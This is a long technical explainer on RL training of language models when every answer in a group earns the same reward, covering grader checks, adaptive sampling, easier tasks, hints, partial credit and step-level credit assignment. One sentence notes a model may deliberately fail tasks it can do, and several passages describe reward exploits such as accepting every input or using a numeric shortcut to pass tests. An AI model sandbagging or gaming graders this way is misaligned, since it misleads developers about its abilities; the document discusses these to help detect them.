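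A grader that makes some errors is much less harmful than one whose scores don't depend on correctness. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports each run's best unit-test score at different rates of artificial error. The best score was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30%, 0.851 at 40% and 0.781 at 50%, where $J$ is zero. All the runs used the same random seed, so small differences mean little. The 0.781 isn't evidence of learning, because a run's best score includes what the model could already do before training.

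A grader can have a good overall $J$ and still be unable to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones on individual tasks. If the answer key wrongly lists 477 as the answer to a problem, the grader will reject every correct solution to that problem, however well it works elsewhere. The reference answers that most need checking are therefore those for problems on which every attempt fails.

A grader can also measure one kind of quality accurately and miss another. A program that compares final numbers distinguishes 467 from 477, but it gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess. If the developer cares about the reasoning, the known bad answers should include a faulty argument that happens to end in 467.

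### Testing the difficulty

Once the grader has passed, the next step is to sample many more answers to a few of the prompts whose answers all earned the same reward. Eight failures are weak evidence, because a model with a success rate of 31% would still fail eight times in a row about 5% of the time. At 95% confidence, $n$ failures without a success rule out success rates above roughly $3/n$, which is 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

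Zhang, Han and colleagues built this kind of search into training. Their method draws eight answers per problem, then draws two more at a time for each problem where all eight were wrong, until one succeeds or the budget runs out. This increased the share of problems in the batch with at least one correct answer by 26%, so some of the all-fail groups had failed by chance.

More sampling can't distinguish a very rare success from an impossible one, but easier versions of the task may help. One could ask how many whole numbers from 1 to 30 are divisible by 3 or by 5. The answer is 10 + 6 − 2 = 14. If the model gets this right, it understands the question, it can write an answer the grader accepts, and it knows to subtract the overlap. One could then replace 30 with 100, 300 and 1,000. A gradual fall in the success rate would suggest that larger numbers are harder for the model, while a sudden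 fall to zero would suggest a mechanical cause, such as the length limit that cut off two of the eight original answers. If even the easiest version fails, reading the answers is likely to be more useful than sampling more of them.

The same tests work in reverse when every episode succeeds. More samples may turn up an occasional failure, and harder versions of the task should produce more of them. If the model still passes when the answer key is deliberately wrong, the grader isn't checking answers against the key.

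| Cause | Known good and bad answers | Many more samples | Easier or harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task too hard | get different scores | rare successes, or none | easier versions succeed |
| Task too easy | get different scores | rare failures, or none | harder versions fail |
| Blind grader | get the same score | no change | no change |

A model may also fail on purpose at a task it could do, and a low success rate alone does not distinguish this from inability.

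### Policies that used to succeed

A policy that now fails every episode may have succeeded earlier in training. If so, the task is possible and the policy may even have been good at it, so the earlier reward curve is worth checking before making the task easier. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) studied how this change from success to failure happens in simulated auctions.

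Suppose an item is worth 10 to the learner, and a rival always bids 5. A bid of 7 wins and earns 3, a bid of 5.1 earns 4.9, and a bid of 4.9 loses and earns nothing. Learning lowers the bids toward 5, because lower winning bids earn more. If an update lowers them too far, most bids lose and earn nothing. REINFORCE without a baseline then doesn't change the policy until a bid wins.

The experiments used five auctions per episode and 50 episodes per round of training. Bids initially averaged 10, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the winning threshold was 5, so the learner easily found rewards at first. In one setting, an actor-critic learner improved in all three runs, then fell to almost zero reward and stayed there. REINFORCE collapsed early in all three runs at the lowest learning rate tested, with or without a baseline.

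The chance of recovery depends on how far the policy has overshot. If the average bid falls to 4 and the spread stays at 0.5, about 2.3% of bids still win, or around six per round. If the average falls to 3, only about three bids in 100,000 win, which is less than one per 100 rounds, so the training run will hardly ever sample a winning bid.

Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at a high reward in every setting that Kumar and colleagues tested. A smoother function for producing the bids also helped. A baseline can help while some bids still win, but it can't guide the learner back to winning bids once almost all of them lose. The actor-critic learner sometimes collapsed even with these changes. Near one collapse, its value estimates were severely wrong and ranked bids on the two sides of the threshold in the wrong order.

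This is a small experiment with three runs per setting, and language models may behave differently. Still, it is easy to test for the same problem by running an earlier checkpoint on the tasks that now fail. If the checkpoint succeeds with the same grader, training has moved the policy away from a solution it once had, and restarting from that checkpoint with smaller updates is a more natural first attempt than changing the tasks.

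### How much signal the rewards carry

Counting zero-variance groups treats a group as either useful or useless. Bay and Yearick derived a finer measure for rewards of 0 and 1. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. The standard deviation of the rewards is then $\sigma=\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of $(G-k)/(G\sigma)$ and each wrong one $-k/(G\sigma)$. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers and $\bar s_-$ the average over the wrong ones. The advantages of the correct answers add up to $k(G-k)/(G\sigma)$. Dividing by $G$ turns this into $\sigma^2/\sigma=\sigma$, and the wrong answers give $-\sigma$ in the same way. The average update is therefore

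$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

By the group-standard-deviation identity, the update moves the policy toward the correct answers and away from the wrong ones, with a strength proportional to the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.33 with one correct answer, 0.5 with four, and 0 with none or eight. The update with one correct answer is therefore about two thirds as strong as with four, if the gradients of correct and wrong answers differ by the same amount in both cases.

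The size of the learning signal depends on how much $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ differ as well as on the standard deviation, although Bay and Yearick describe it as the standard deviation alone. The identity leaves out clipping and the penalty for moving away from the reference model. In Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier is $\sigma^2$, so groups in which nearly all the rewards are the same count for less.

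The identity describes the sampled group. The expected gradient, over all the answers the model could write, can also be tiny when the model is far from its best possible performance. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved this for rewards between −1 and 1. If $V(x;\theta)$ is the expected reward on prompt $x$, then

$$\lVert\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\rVert\le 6L\,\gamma(x;\theta)\,\big(\operatorname{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\big)^{2/3}.$$

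Here $L$ is the output length, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly a change in the parameters can affect the model's logits. The average reward doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If nearly every answer a model is likely to write earns 0.4 out of 1, the gradient is close to zero even though much better answers exist.

The bound is loose for rewards of 0 and 1. When the success rate falls from 50% to 0.1%, its last factor falls only from 0.63 to 0.10. The gradient equals the success rate times the average log-probability gradient of the successful answers, so it would typically shrink about 500-fold.

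Razin and colleagues proved a similar result for PPO, with an extra term for how far the policy has moved since it produced the samples. That term is zero at the start of each round of updates. They also explain that an optimizer such as Adam doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with a tiny gradient still contributes little compared with the others.

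The paper's experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because they used GPT-2 and T5-base. In three of seven datasets, many prompts had low rewards that hardly varied, and reinforcement learning barely improved the results. Higher learning rates, temperature changes and an entropy bonus were not enough, but a little supervised training before the reinforcement learning helped. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts led to 96% of the final reward reached with supervised training on all of them.

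Variation is necessary for learning, but it isn't sufficient, as the coin-tossing grader shows. What matters is whether the rewards depend on the actions. Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, measure this with the mutual information between the action $A$ and the return $Z$, given the situation $S$:

$$I(A;Z\mid S)=\mathbb{E}_{s,a}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Z\mid s,a)\,\|\,p(Z\mid s)\big)\Big].$$

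The term inside the brackets compares the distribution of returns after one action with the distribution of returns averaged over all the actions the policy might take. If the action makes no difference, the two distributions are identical and the term is zero. Arumugam and colleagues call a task information-sparse if this quantity is very small for every policy the learner might start with.

In the earlier example, the model subtracts the overlap with a probability of 0.2, and subtracting always earns 1 while not subtracting earns 0. The action carries 0.72 bits of information about the return. If the probability of subtracting is only 0.001, the figure falls to about 0.01 bits. The action carries no information if both choices earn 1 or if a coin toss decides the reward.

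This measure separates information sparsity from sparse rewards. After adding 1 to every reward, none is zero, so the rewards are no longer sparse. But the two choices now earn 2 and 1 instead of 1 and 0, and the information is still 0.72 bits. This assumes that the learner can't change the length of the episode. If it can, a bonus of 1 per step also rewards it for taking longer. Unlike a constant bonus, a reward for getting closer to a goal can add information because different moves earn different amounts.

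### What a log of equal rewards can't settle

Even with a sound grader and a task the model can do, equal rewards may leave open whether an action helped. Zhang's proof of this, which the earlier example of the server cache illustrates, uses a hidden condition that is present half the time. The agent takes action 1 exactly when the condition is present and action 0 when it is absent, and the reward is always 1. There are two possible worlds:

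| Hidden condition | What the log shows | World A: the other action would earn | World B: the other action would earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | action 0, reward 1 | 1 | 0 |
| present | action 1, reward 1 | 0 | 1 |

In world A, action 0 would fail half the time and action 1 never would, so choosing action 1 raises the average reward by 1/2. In world B the roles are reversed, so choosing action 1 lowers it by 1/2.

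Both worlds produce the same log, so collecting more episodes of the same kind or analysing them with a larger network can't show whether the credit is positive or negative. A language model acting as a judge might guess correctly, using knowledge from outside the log about how servers usually work.

Recording the hidden condition wouldn't be enough either, because the log would still contain no case of action 0 with the condition present, or of action 1 with it absent. Estimating an action's effect from logs requires that both actions sometimes occur in the same situation and that nothing unrecorded influences both the choice of action and the outcome.

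As with the server, restoring the earlier state and trying both actions would settle the question. Zhang proves that the average reward difference over many such pairs is an unbiased estimate of the effect if both branches then use the same policy, grader and rules for randomness. In this example, half of the restored states would reveal a failure, and one failure would be enough to show which world is the actual one. The chance of seeing no failures in five pairs is about 3%. Choosing the agent's action by coin toss would also work, because one of the two actions would then fail in half of the episodes that used it.

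Restoring the state can be difficult. Giving the model the same text again doesn't reset a database, a web page or a server, and it may not reproduce the model's internal state exactly. Zhang therefore recommends repeating the same action from the same restored state to see how much the outcomes vary. A difference between two actions counts as evidence only if it is larger than that variation.

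## Changing the tasks, the sampling or the grader so that rewards differ

The remedy that takes the least programming is to discard zero-variance groups and sample new ones to refill the batch. *DAPO* (2025) introduced this as dynamic sampling. The benefit comes from the new groups. As a model improves, it solves more prompts on every attempt, so without refilling, each batch would contain fewer groups with mixed rewards and its gradient would get noisier.

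If about half of the groups have zero variance, as Koyluoglu found, refilling a batch requires generating about two groups for each one kept. *DAPO* reports that training with refilling still reached the same performance faster. A few very long answers often determine how long generation takes, so the extra groups may add little waiting time.

The model learns nothing from the prompts that dynamic sampling discards. If the model solves a prompt 1% of the time, all eight attempts fail in 92% of its groups of eight, so the software nearly always discards it. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that this biases training towards prompts of medium difficulty. Removing such prompts permanently would be worse, because they can become useful later. Koyluoglu cites a training run for a search agent in which about 20% of the queries went from earning equal rewards to earning different ones.

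### Spending samples where they are most useful

*Reinforce-Ada* gives hard prompts a larger sampling budget instead. This can help a lot when the model can solve a problem but rarely does. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) gives the example of a problem with a 5% success rate. The model is almost certain to solve it at least once in 256 attempts, yet 66% of its groups of eight attempts contain no success. On average, the first success takes 20 attempts at a success rate of 5% and 1,000 at 0.1%.

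One success is usually not enough to teach a model a rare action. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on a puzzle game, then used reinforcement learning to teach them an action that was right but rare. In each run, the model learned the action everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether it learned was the expected number of groups containing a success, and about 35 such groups gave even odds.

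Suppose the figure of 35 applied to a problem with a success rate of 0.1%. A group of eight answers contains a success 0.8% of the time, so getting 35 groups with a success would take about 35,000 answers. A group of 256 contains one 23% of the time, so getting 35 would take about 40,000 answers. Larger groups therefore don't reduce the number of answers needed. The figure of 35 is only a rough guide, because the models had at most 85 million parameters and the threshold changed with model size and learning rate.

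Zhang and colleagues' method draws extra answers for problems where every answer failed, until one succeeds. It cut total computation by about 48% with equal or slightly better accuracy. Much of the saving came from training on about 4.6 answers per problem instead of 16. For groups that still fail after the extra sampling, the method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, so eight failures give a baseline of 1/10 instead of 0. The advantages are then nonzero but the same for all eight answers, so training can't favour the best of them.

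A developer can also use the sampling budget on prompts that the model solves about half the time, where the standard deviation of the rewards is largest and the GRPO update is therefore strongest. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) first generate a few pilot answers per prompt, then use the rest of the budget on prompts with a pilot success rate between 12.5% and 75%. The range extends further below 50% than above it because prompts tend to get easier during training, which moves hard prompts toward 50% and easy prompts further away from it.

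With 128 answers per prompt, a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 10.6 million answers to reach the best accuracy of ordinary GRPO, compared with 16.0 million using GRPO itself and 42.0 million using DAPO. With only 16 answers per prompt, the advantage over GRPO almost disappeared (1.93 million answers against 1.97 million).

Pilot answers are unnecessary if the software can predict which prompts will give mixed rewards. Koyluoglu sorts prompts into nine bins by how often the untrained model solved them, then updates an estimate for each bin during training. Separate estimates for each prompt would rarely be updated, because the average prompt came up at most 0.21 times in a run. The method raised the best accuracy from 41.6% to 42.9%, compared with 37.5% for the untrained model. DAPO needed 2.1 times as many answers to reach the same accuracy. Choosing the prompts once, before training,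 gave half to two thirds of the gain.

*LEEPS* (Liang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares several prompt-selection methods on the same data. MoPPS and DPS predict a prompt's usefulness from its past results. The LEEPS method also uses the results of prompts that the model represents similarly, and it reserves part of each batch for prompts that are new or gave equal rewards last time.

| Method | Average score, 1.5B model | Answers generated | Hours | Average score, 7B model | Answers generated | Hours |
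|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, random prompts | 37.0 | 573,000 | 6.8 | 45.2 | 369,000 | 12.1 |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.0 | 1,260,000 | 10.4 | 45.6 | 768,000 | 16.4 |
| MoPPS | 38.0 | 573,000 | 7.0 | 45.8 | 369,000 | 12.7 |
| DPS | 38.2 | 573,000 | 7.0 | 45.8 | 369,000 | 12.7 |
| LEEPS | 39.2 | 573,000 | 6.8 | 47.5 | 369,000 | 12.1 |

Training on random prompts added 18 points to the smaller model's score and 22 to the larger one's, and better selection added about one to two more. These methods make training more efficient, but they don't help with problems the model never solves. In Koyluoglu's experiments, the gain came mostly from problems of medium difficulty that the model learned to solve every time.

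### Adding easier tasks

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run on a task far beyond the model's ability, where the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. A training set of mixed difficulty can also contain many problems that are too hard for the model. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) found that Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 problems. After 1,200 steps of GRPO on the full set, the model still failed all eight attempts at more than three quarters of those 147.

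In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied this situation with a search puzzle on star graphs, which have several branches running outwards from a centre. The model gets a list of which nodes are connected, the centre and the tip of one branch, and has to write the path from the centre to the tip. In a Degree-3-Path-3 graph, the centre has three branches and each path has three nodes, so an answer might be 4, 2, 7. The hard task was Degree-10-Path-10, with ten branches and ten nodes per path.

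The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved the hard task. Picking a branch at random and following it to the end without a mistake would succeed about one time in ten, so the model apparently couldn't do even that reliably. Prakash and Buvanesh tried four training methods, and each ended with a success rate of zero.

| Method | What it rewards | What happened on Degree-10-Path-10 |
|---|---|---|
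| Dr. GRPO | a correct final path | every answer earned 0 |
| VinePPO | steps after which fresh continuations succeed more often | no continuation succeeded, so every step scored 0 |
| Progress rewards | the same, but a different policy (the prover) writes the continuations | the usual prover never succeeded either |
| Best-of-N training | at least one success among N answers | very large penalties for failure made the model repeat characters |

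VinePPO and progress rewards are about five times slower per update, so they got about five times as long to train. The model started with a success rate of about 20% on Degree-3-Path-3, and all four methods solved it, so a simple programming error is an unlikely explanation. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model stopped the repetition in best-of-N training but didn't produce any successes.

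Prakash and Buvanesh also tried the progress rewards with better provers, which solved the hard task about 65% and 85% of the time. With these provers, 50% to 60% of the step scores were non-zero, but the model still learned nothing useful and often filled its answers with repeated words. The suggested explanation is that the provers behaved too differently from the model. A step may help a prover that can finish the solution from there but be useless to a model that can't.

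Unmodified Dr. GRPO worked when half of the training set was Degree-5-Path-5 graphs. The model learned these first and then began to solve the Degree-10-Path-10 graphs. Most of the skill seems to carry over directly, since the 65% prover had trained only on Degree-5-Path-5.

Two other easy tasks didn't help. With Degree-2-Path-5 graphs in the training set, the model learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which fails when there are ten branches. In Degree-5-Path-2 graphs, the target is next to the centre, so the model only had to look it up in the list and never learned to back out of a wrong branch. In both cases the average training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the set and none of the hard half. Degree-5-Path-5 graphs are small enough for the model to manage but still require it to follow a branch, back up and try the next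 one.

It can be hard to tell in advance which easier task will teach the right procedure. Prakash and Buvanesh therefore recommend including tasks of every available difficulty, and a mixture of all four graph types worked. But that mixture contained Degree-5-Path-5, so the result doesn't show that a mixture of unsuitable tasks would work.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with tasks of about equal difficulty. Its benchmark, DELTA, includes puzzles based on the Flash game Manufactoria, rewritten in a new programming language that no model could have seen. The model writes a program that accepts or rejects robots according to the coloured tape they carry. In the target family, HAS, the program must accept tapes that contain a sequence such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

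The model trained on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families, REGEX or COMPR. REGEX puzzles, like HAS puzzles, involve finding patterns in the tape, and after training on them the model learned to solve nearly all HAS puzzles. Its success rate on HAS stayed low after training on COMPR puzzles, which treat the colours as binary digits and compare the resulting number with a threshold.

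Easy tasks can slow learning on hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected 256 maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Training on these alone raised the success rate on them from 0.6% to 13.6%. When the training set also included 256 easier problems, the rate reached only 8.2%, and with 1,000 easier problems it reached 2.2%. In a smaller test with one hard problem and one easy one, the easy problem sped up learning on the hard one slightly if the two were closely related, but slowed it considerably if they were unrelated. Qu and colleagues attribute the slowdown to ray interference, in which updates favour problems that already earn rewards and hold back progress on the rest.

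These results are compatible with the star-graph experiment. The star-graph model earned no reward on the hard task, so the easy tasks had no hard-task signal to outweigh. The maths model occasionally solved a hard problem, and many unrelated easy problems could outweigh those few successes. A developer who adds easier tasks should therefore track the success rate on the hard ones separately.

If no related easier tasks exist, it may be possible to make some. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) rewrites problems that the model failed 64 times into formats that are easier to answer. The problem about multiples of 3 and 5 could become multiple choice, with 467 as one of four options, though a blind guess would then succeed a quarter of the time. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses self-play, where the model also generates problems to train on. The model eventually solved close to 10% of 1,346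 problems that the best ordinary reinforcement learning run had never solved in 4 million attempts.

### Starting partway through a solution

A hint makes a problem easier without replacing it. If the prompt gives the counts (333 multiples of 3, 200 multiples of 5 and 66 multiples of both), the model only has to combine them. Some of its answers will then be right and some wrong, so GRPO has different rewards to compare.

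Zhu and Han measured how much help Qwen3-1.7B needed with their 147 unsolved problems. They had a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write a solution to each problem in numbered steps, then gave Qwen3-1.7B the first part.

| Share of the solution shown | None | 25% | 50% | 75% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

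However, training with a hint strengthens what the model writes after the hint. In the example, the model gets practice in subtracting 66 but none in realizing that it should count the numbers divisible by both 3 and 5. There won't be a hint when the model is used, so it must somehow learn to do without one.

Zhu and Han withdraw the hints gradually. Their method shows a random number of steps, up to a maximum set for each problem. When at least half of the answers succeed, the maximum drops to the number just used, and it never rises. By the end of training, 60% of the prompts had no hint, compared with 40% for an older method that brings hints back after failures.

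After training on 128 of the unsolved problems, the model averaged 47.3% on nine benchmarks when tested without hints, compared with 44.3% after GRPO on all 2,000 problems and 36.8% before training. Supervised training on the complete solutions to the same 128 problems reached 39.8%. Both GRPO runs had the same number of updates, so the method reduced the number of training problems but not the computation. It also needed a stronger model to write the solutions. *Placing Puzzle Pieces Where They Matter* (2026) instead withdraws hints on a schedule, removing the least valuable piece each time a problem has come up a set number of times.

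Qu and colleagues keep the hints throughout training. Half of the hard prompts include the shortest opening of a human-written solution that lets the model succeed once, and the other half are the same problems without hints. On the hard problems without hints, the success rate was 15.5% after this training and 13.6% after training with no hints. The gap was much larger when the training set also contained 1,000 easy problems, with success rates of 14.0% and 2.2%. In that setting, the score on HMMT 2025, a set of competition problems not used in training, rose from 37.0% to 40.5%.

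One of their experiments helps explain how the skill carries over to problems without hints. When told not to repeat or rephrase any part of the hint, the model did better on the hinted problems and worse on the unhinted ones. Models often go back over earlier steps while they reason. A model that restates part of the hint in its own words gets rewarded for writing it, and may later write something similar without the hint.

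Another approach, *Off-Context GRPO* (2026), uses the hint only to generate answers, then computes the update as if the model had written them in response to the original prompt. To correct for this, it weights each answer by its probability without the hint divided by its probability with the hint. If an answer is a thousand times less likely without the hint, an exact correction gives it a weight of 0.001. Useful answers then appear more often but each has a smaller effect, so the gradient estimate becomes less noisy without the expected gradient becoming larger.

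A rising training reward is weak evidence that a model is learning to solve problems unaided. Wang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Tell the Answer, Truly Guide the Reasoning During RL Rollouts*, found that when hints contained parts of the answer, the training reward rose quickly but accuracy on a standard maths test hardly changed. They preferred general advice, which in the counting problem might be to check whether any number gets counted twice. With such advice, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.1% on four maths benchmarks, compared with 39.9% for both ordinary GRPO and a method that shows partial solutions. Giving less weight to unstable updates raised the average to 42.9%.

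*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write the hints from the problem, a failed attempt and the reference solution. The hint writer earns more reward when its hints produce mixed results and when the successful answers rely on them less. This discourages hints that give the answer away.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on physics problems that it almost never solved, and supplied each problem's physical setup in five different ways. This changed the model's behaviour during training, but Yang could not show any improvement over plain reinforcement learning on new problems. The run was small, and physics may require knowledge that a short hint can't teach. Still, the result is a good reason to judge training with hints by the success rate on unseen problems without hints.

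### Changing the grader

None of these remedies works if the grader gives every answer the same score. Dynamic sampling would discard every group and never fill a batch. Extra samples, easier tasks and hints would change the answers but not their scores. If the cause is a bug, such as rejecting 467 because it isn't in a box, the developer should fix it. In other cases the grader works as intended but is too coarse to separate the answers the model actually writes.

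Partial credit can give different wrong answers different rewards. In the counting problem, a grader could give 0.2 for each of the numbers 333, 200 and 66 and 0.4 for the final answer. The answer that gets the last subtraction wrong and gives 477 would earn 0.6, the two that forget the overlap and give 533 would earn 0.4, and the guess of 500 would earn nothing. But the answer that subtracts the overlap twice would earn the same 0.6 as the answer of 477, and so would one that simply listed every number from 1 to 400.

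Sun and colleagues show that partial credit can help but has limits. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS puzzles in 128 attempts each, and GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed all the tests. Rewarding the share of tests passed gave the model something to learn from, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than one program in 10,000 passing every test. This reward is also easy to exploit, because if half of the tests contain tapes that the program should accept, a program that accepts everything earns 0.5 without reading the tape.

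Sun and colleagues then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, starting from the partly trained model. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a pattern known as grokking. Each step used 768 answers, so even a success rate of 0.1% would have produced about three successes every four steps. The plateau therefore differs from the 156 steps at exactly zero, although the two can look the same on a chart. Logging the number of successes as well as the average reward would help distinguish them.

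Saving successful programs and reusing them in later updates made the jump happen earlier, but training then took longer to converge. The partial-credit stage doesn't always work. On a harder family called PREPEND, the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed all the tests.

With GRPO, a tiny partial credit can dominate an update. If a grader adds 0.01 for neat formatting and the answers in a group otherwise earn the same reward, formatting alone determines which answers the update reinforces.

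**Pairwise ranking** suits work that is easier to compare than to score. A judge, which may be another model, compares each answer with every other answer in the group, and the reward is the share of comparisons won. With four answers and no ties or contradictions, the rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. This could give different rewards to four answers that all reach 467, if the judge prefers a sound derivation to a lucky guess.

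Ranking the four answers gives them different rewards even when they are equally good, and the differences are then just noise. If the judge tends to prefer long or confident answers, the model will learn to write those. The average reward in a group is also always 0.5, so it can't show whether the model is getting better or worse. Comparing new answers with a fixed set of older ones would show this.

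**A harder test** is useful when every answer passes. Suppose the model has memorized 467. The test could ask for the count up to 100, 1,000 and 2,000 in the same episode and reward the model only if it answers 47, 467 and 933, so memorizing 467 would no longer be enough.

This test has a loophole too. Out of every 15 consecutive whole numbers, 7 are divisible by 3 or by 5, so a model could multiply the limit by 7/15 and round to the nearest whole number. That gives the right answer for all three limits without any reasoning about overlaps. The shortcut fails for a limit of 1,004, where it gives 469 but the correct answer is 334 + 200 − 66 = 468. A new test can also be so hard that no answer passes, which makes the rewards equal again, at zero.

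## Assigning credit inside episodes that scored the same

A wrong answer usually contains some correct work. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EP-GRPO*, had a language model check each step of the answers to 500 maths problems, without telling it whether the final answer was right. It found that 51.5% of the steps in wrong answers were correct, and that 6.6% of those in right answers were mistaken. In the counting problem, for example, the answer of 477 goes wrong only at the last subtraction. If training could reward the correct counts and penalize the subtraction, the model could learn something from eight failures.

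Many methods give each step its own credit, but they do very different things when all the final rewards are equal.

| How the method assigns credit | Step credit when every final reward is the same |
|---|---|
| It divides the final reward among the steps | zero, at least on average |
| It runs new continuations from points inside the episode | zero, unless some continuation earns a different reward |
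| It judges the steps using other information | can differ between steps |
| It uses the sign of the shared reward | the same sign for every answer in the group |

### Dividing up the final reward

Return decomposition turns credit assignment into a prediction problem. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2019) trains a network to predict the episode's return after every step and credits each step with the change in the prediction. Suppose the predicted chance of success rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the model writes that it must subtract the overlap. That line gets a credit of 0.4, long before the final answer appears. The best policies stay the same as long as the credits in each episode add up to its return.

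In the ideal case, the expected credit is a difference between two expected returns,

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1},s_t,a_t]=q(s_t,a_t)-q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}),$$

where $q(s_t,a_t)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. If every episode earns $c$, then $q$ equals $c$ everywhere and the difference is zero. A network that learned from varied rewards can still give useful credit for a while, as PPO's value network can.

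Hindsight credit assignment works backwards from the outcome. Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, compare the probability $\pi(a\mid s)$ that the policy takes an action with the probability $h(a\mid s,z)$ that it took that action, given that the episode ended with return $z$. The advantage of the action is then

$$A(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,Z)}\right)Z\right],$$

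averaged over episodes in which the policy took it. Take the earlier model that subtracts the overlap with a probability of 0.2 and succeeds only when it does. Given a success, it certainly subtracted, so $h$ is 1 and the advantage is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If every episode succeeds whatever the model does, a success reveals nothing about the action. In that case $h$ is also 0.2, and the advantage is 1 − 0.2/0.2 = 0.

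A second version uses the later states of the episode instead of its return. It multiplies the reward at each later state by $h/\pi-1$, where $h$ is now the probability of the action given that later state. If every episode fails and earns 0, the credit is again zero. If every episode earns 1, an action gets positive credit for an ending it made more likely and negative credit for one it made less likely. These credits cancel on average, like the other effects of a constant reward.

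This version is more useful when rewards differ. In one experiment, one action jumps to the end of a chain of states, while the other takes a longer path there. With hindsight credit, the estimate of the shortcut's value stayed fairly accurate even when the policy rarely took the shortcut, because episodes that used the long path also provided evidence about it.

Newer versions for language-model agents differ in how they treat failures. With rewards of 0 and 1, *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) builds its hindsight distribution only from successful episodes, so it can't build one from a group of failures. *RELACE* (2026) uses failures too. After an episode ends, it adds the final observation to the prompt and measures how likely the old policy would have been to take the same actions given that observation. These probabilities can differ between steps even when every episode fails, since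 one agent may end on an error message and another on the wrong web page. But they only show how closely an action is tied to that ending. The step that caused a failure could stand out as clearly as a useful one, so deciding which to reward requires more information.

### Trying again from the middle of an episode

New continuations can provide some of that information. VinePPO, as Zhang describes it, has the model finish an answer several times from a point partway through, and uses the average reward as the value of that point. The credit for a step can then be the value after it minus the value before it. VinePPO did better than PPO with a learned value network on two sets of maths problems.

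Suppose the model reaches the answer 477 in three steps. In step 1 it counts 333 and 200, in step 2 it finds the overlap of 66 and plans to subtract it, and in step 3 it writes 533 − 66 = 477. The model then writes ten continuations from each of the first three points in the table. In case A, all 30 continuations fail. In case B, one of the ten written after step 2 succeeds.

| Point in the answer | Value, case A | Credit for the step, case A | Value, case B | Credit for the step, case B |
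|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| After step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| After step 3 (finished) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |

In case A, which occurred on the hard star graphs, the 30 continuations add nothing. In case B, a single success is enough to reward step 2 and penalize step 3, even though the original answer still earns 0. The same method works on all-success groups if some continuations fail.

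The credit in case B comes from a new outcome, so this method is partly exploration from a better starting point. If the true success rate is 2% from the start and 10% after step 2, ten attempts from the start have an 18% chance of at least one success, while ten continuations after step 2 have a 65% chance. The estimates are also noisy, because the other 35% of the time all ten continuations fail and step 2 gets no credit. More continuations would help, but the compute needed grows with both the number of points and the number of continuations at each.

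Choosing one promising point takes less compute. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) have the model reread a failed answer, name the first wrong step, and write several new continuations from just before it. Their method, SRPO, compares these continuations with each other as GRPO would, but trains only on the new text, not the shared opening. In the example, the model should go back to the end of step 2. If two of four continuations reach 467, those two get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. If all four fail, the advantages are zero again.

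In the paper's theory, how much a good choice of reset point reduces the number of samples needed depends on $p$, the share of the situations a policy reaches in which some action would improve the expected reward by at least a set amount. If improvement elsewhere is negligible, an algorithm that resets only to these situations needs about $p^2$ times as many samples as one that resets at random, or about a hundredth as many when $p$ = 0.1. If $p$ is zero, as it is when every continuation from every point fails, the algorithm makes no update.

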